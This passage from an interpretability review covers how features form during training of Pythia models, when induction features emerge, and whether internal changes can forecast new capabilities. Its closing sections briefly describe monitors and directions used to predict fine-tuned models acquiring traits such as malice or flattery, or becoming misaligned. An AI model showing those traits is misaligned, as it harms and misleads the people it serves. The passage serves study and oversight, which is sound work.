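All the checkpoints share one list of feature strengths, $f(x)$, but each has its own decoder, which reconstructs that checkpoint's activity from the list. If a feature doesn't exist yet at a checkpoint, the sparsity penalty pushes its decoder vector there towards zero, so the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present. To check this, the researchers trained probes to detect features at each checkpoint. The probes' errors were lower where the vectors were longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

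They applied this to one middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around training step 1,000. Before that, the models had mainly learned how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. Features then sometimes appeared abruptly, as they would have to if the single-feature view were right, but often built up slowly.

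Around the same step, most features also rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their old directions. Copying a feature from a late checkpoint into a checkpoint from before step 1,000 is therefore especially likely to fail.

More complex features tended to peak later in training, though the relation was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

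The researchers also studied subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" appeared later. Three of the features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so the model seems to have kept the ability while changing which parts it relied on most.

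Removing a few dozen features at one layer disrupted performance on this task and two others, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it. Ge and colleagues call these features necessary and sufficient, but they are sufficient only in a weak sense, because the rest of the network was still working. The evidence is also less clear at early checkpoints, because the crosscoder calculates each feature's strength from all 32 checkpoints together. When the researchers rebuild an early model's activity from a few features, some of the information may come from later, more capable versions of the model.

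### Features for induction that come late

In the larger Pythia model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a word appears for the second time in the same pair, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits a circuit in which the induction features depend on the previous-token features.

It is harder to reconcile with the timing of induction heads. Pythia models process about 2 million tokens per step, so the previous-token features appeared after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens, and the induction features after roughly 20 to 200 billion. Olsson and colleagues found that their models' induction heads had formed by about 5 billion tokens. Unless Pythia's formed much later, most of its induction features appeared after the model had gained the general ability to continue a pattern.

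One explanation is that the induction heads provide a general mechanism, and the model later develops features for particular kinds of repetition. Another is that a crosscoder at a single layer misses features that formed earlier in other layers. If the first explanation is right, a researcher who waited for clearly recognisable induction features would notice the capability long after the model had acquired it.

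Grammatical features also continue to develop after accuracy stops rising. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, features that respond to particular tokens gave way to more abstract ones, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs. These abstract features appeared too late to have caused the rise in accuracy, but they may make the ability more general in ways that the test doesn't measure.

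Kendiukhov describes something similar for facts that a model learns during further pre-training. A rough circuit forms first, and its connections change rapidly. Once they settle, training mainly improves the calculations within the circuit. Deeper layers learn to extract the fact before lower layers enrich their representation of it. The model learns facts more easily when they relate to what it already knows.

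The parts that carry out a capability may also change after the capability is stable. Barez and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. They also cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that some induction heads turn into heads that represent which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. A capability can therefore outlast the parts that first produced it, which is hard to explain if it consists of a few identifiable features.

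### How much it means to come first

An internal change that comes before a capability might give developers an early warning, but coming first is an easy condition to meet. If most features in a Pythia model begin to form around step 1,000, almost any capability that appears at step 5,000 will come after some related feature. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report clear thresholds, in both training time and model size, at which features for various subjects emerge. A feature that crosses its threshold isn't necessarily about to produce a new ability.

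To judge a warning sign, researchers need to know how often it appears without a capability jump following. Suppose 200 mechanisms form during a training run and ten of them lead to a jump. A researcher who works backwards from the ten jumps will find a precursor every time, but a developer who raised an alarm for each new mechanism would be wrong 190 times out of 200. Researchers can't measure this false alarm rate in studies that begin with a known capability.

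Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers analyse the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it and then apply the measure to saved checkpoints. They developed the progress measures for grokking this way, and someone watching that network for the first time wouldn't have known what to measure.

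Researchers can calculate some measures without first working out the mechanism. One is the local learning coefficient, which estimates the size of the region of similar weights that give nearly the same loss. In 2025 a group led by another Wang calculated versions of it for individual attention heads throughout the training of a two-layer transformer. Heads with the same function followed similar curves, and the measure led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described or was looking for, which memorises common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps. But the coefficient takes a lot of computation, researchers have tried the per-head versions only on toy models, and nobody has used it to predict a transition before it happened.

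### Predictions made in advance

A few studies have made forecasts before training finished. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues used smaller models or early checkpoints of the same run to try to predict whether a large model would memorise a particular passage. They argued that missing a passage is a worse error than a false alarm, because it means training a full model that then leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only the small amount of compute used for a trial run.

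The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues comes closest to forecasting a jump. Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast rare harmful answers instead. They found that the highest risk in a small sample of queries grows predictably with the number of queries, and extrapolated this growth to up to 1,000 times as many queries. None of these three methods requires knowing how the model produces the behaviour.

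Researchers can use a model's internal activity to forecast some effects of fine-tuning, mostly on dispositions. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Before fine-tuning, they can project the training examples onto such a direction to identify those likely to instil the trait. The persona features that OpenAI researchers found in GPT-4o also help predict which fine-tuned models will become misaligned.

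The first forecasts based on a model's internals concern traits, which makes sense because a monitor for a trait may need to track only one direction. To forecast that a model is about to learn to add or to plan a rhyme, a developer would have to know which parts the ability depends on, which of them already exist and how strongly they are connected.

It would be fairly simple to set up a fair test of whether a progress measure can warn of a capability before it appears. Researchers could identify a mechanism and develop a progress measure for it in one training run, fix a warning threshold, and then apply the measure and threshold to a run with a different random seed or a larger model before testing that model's behaviour. Grokking and induction heads would be good first cases because both are well understood and appear in networks small enough to train many times. Success in these cases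 wouldn't show that the method works for a capability no earlier model had, which is the more worrying case, because researchers would have no finished mechanism from which to build the measure.
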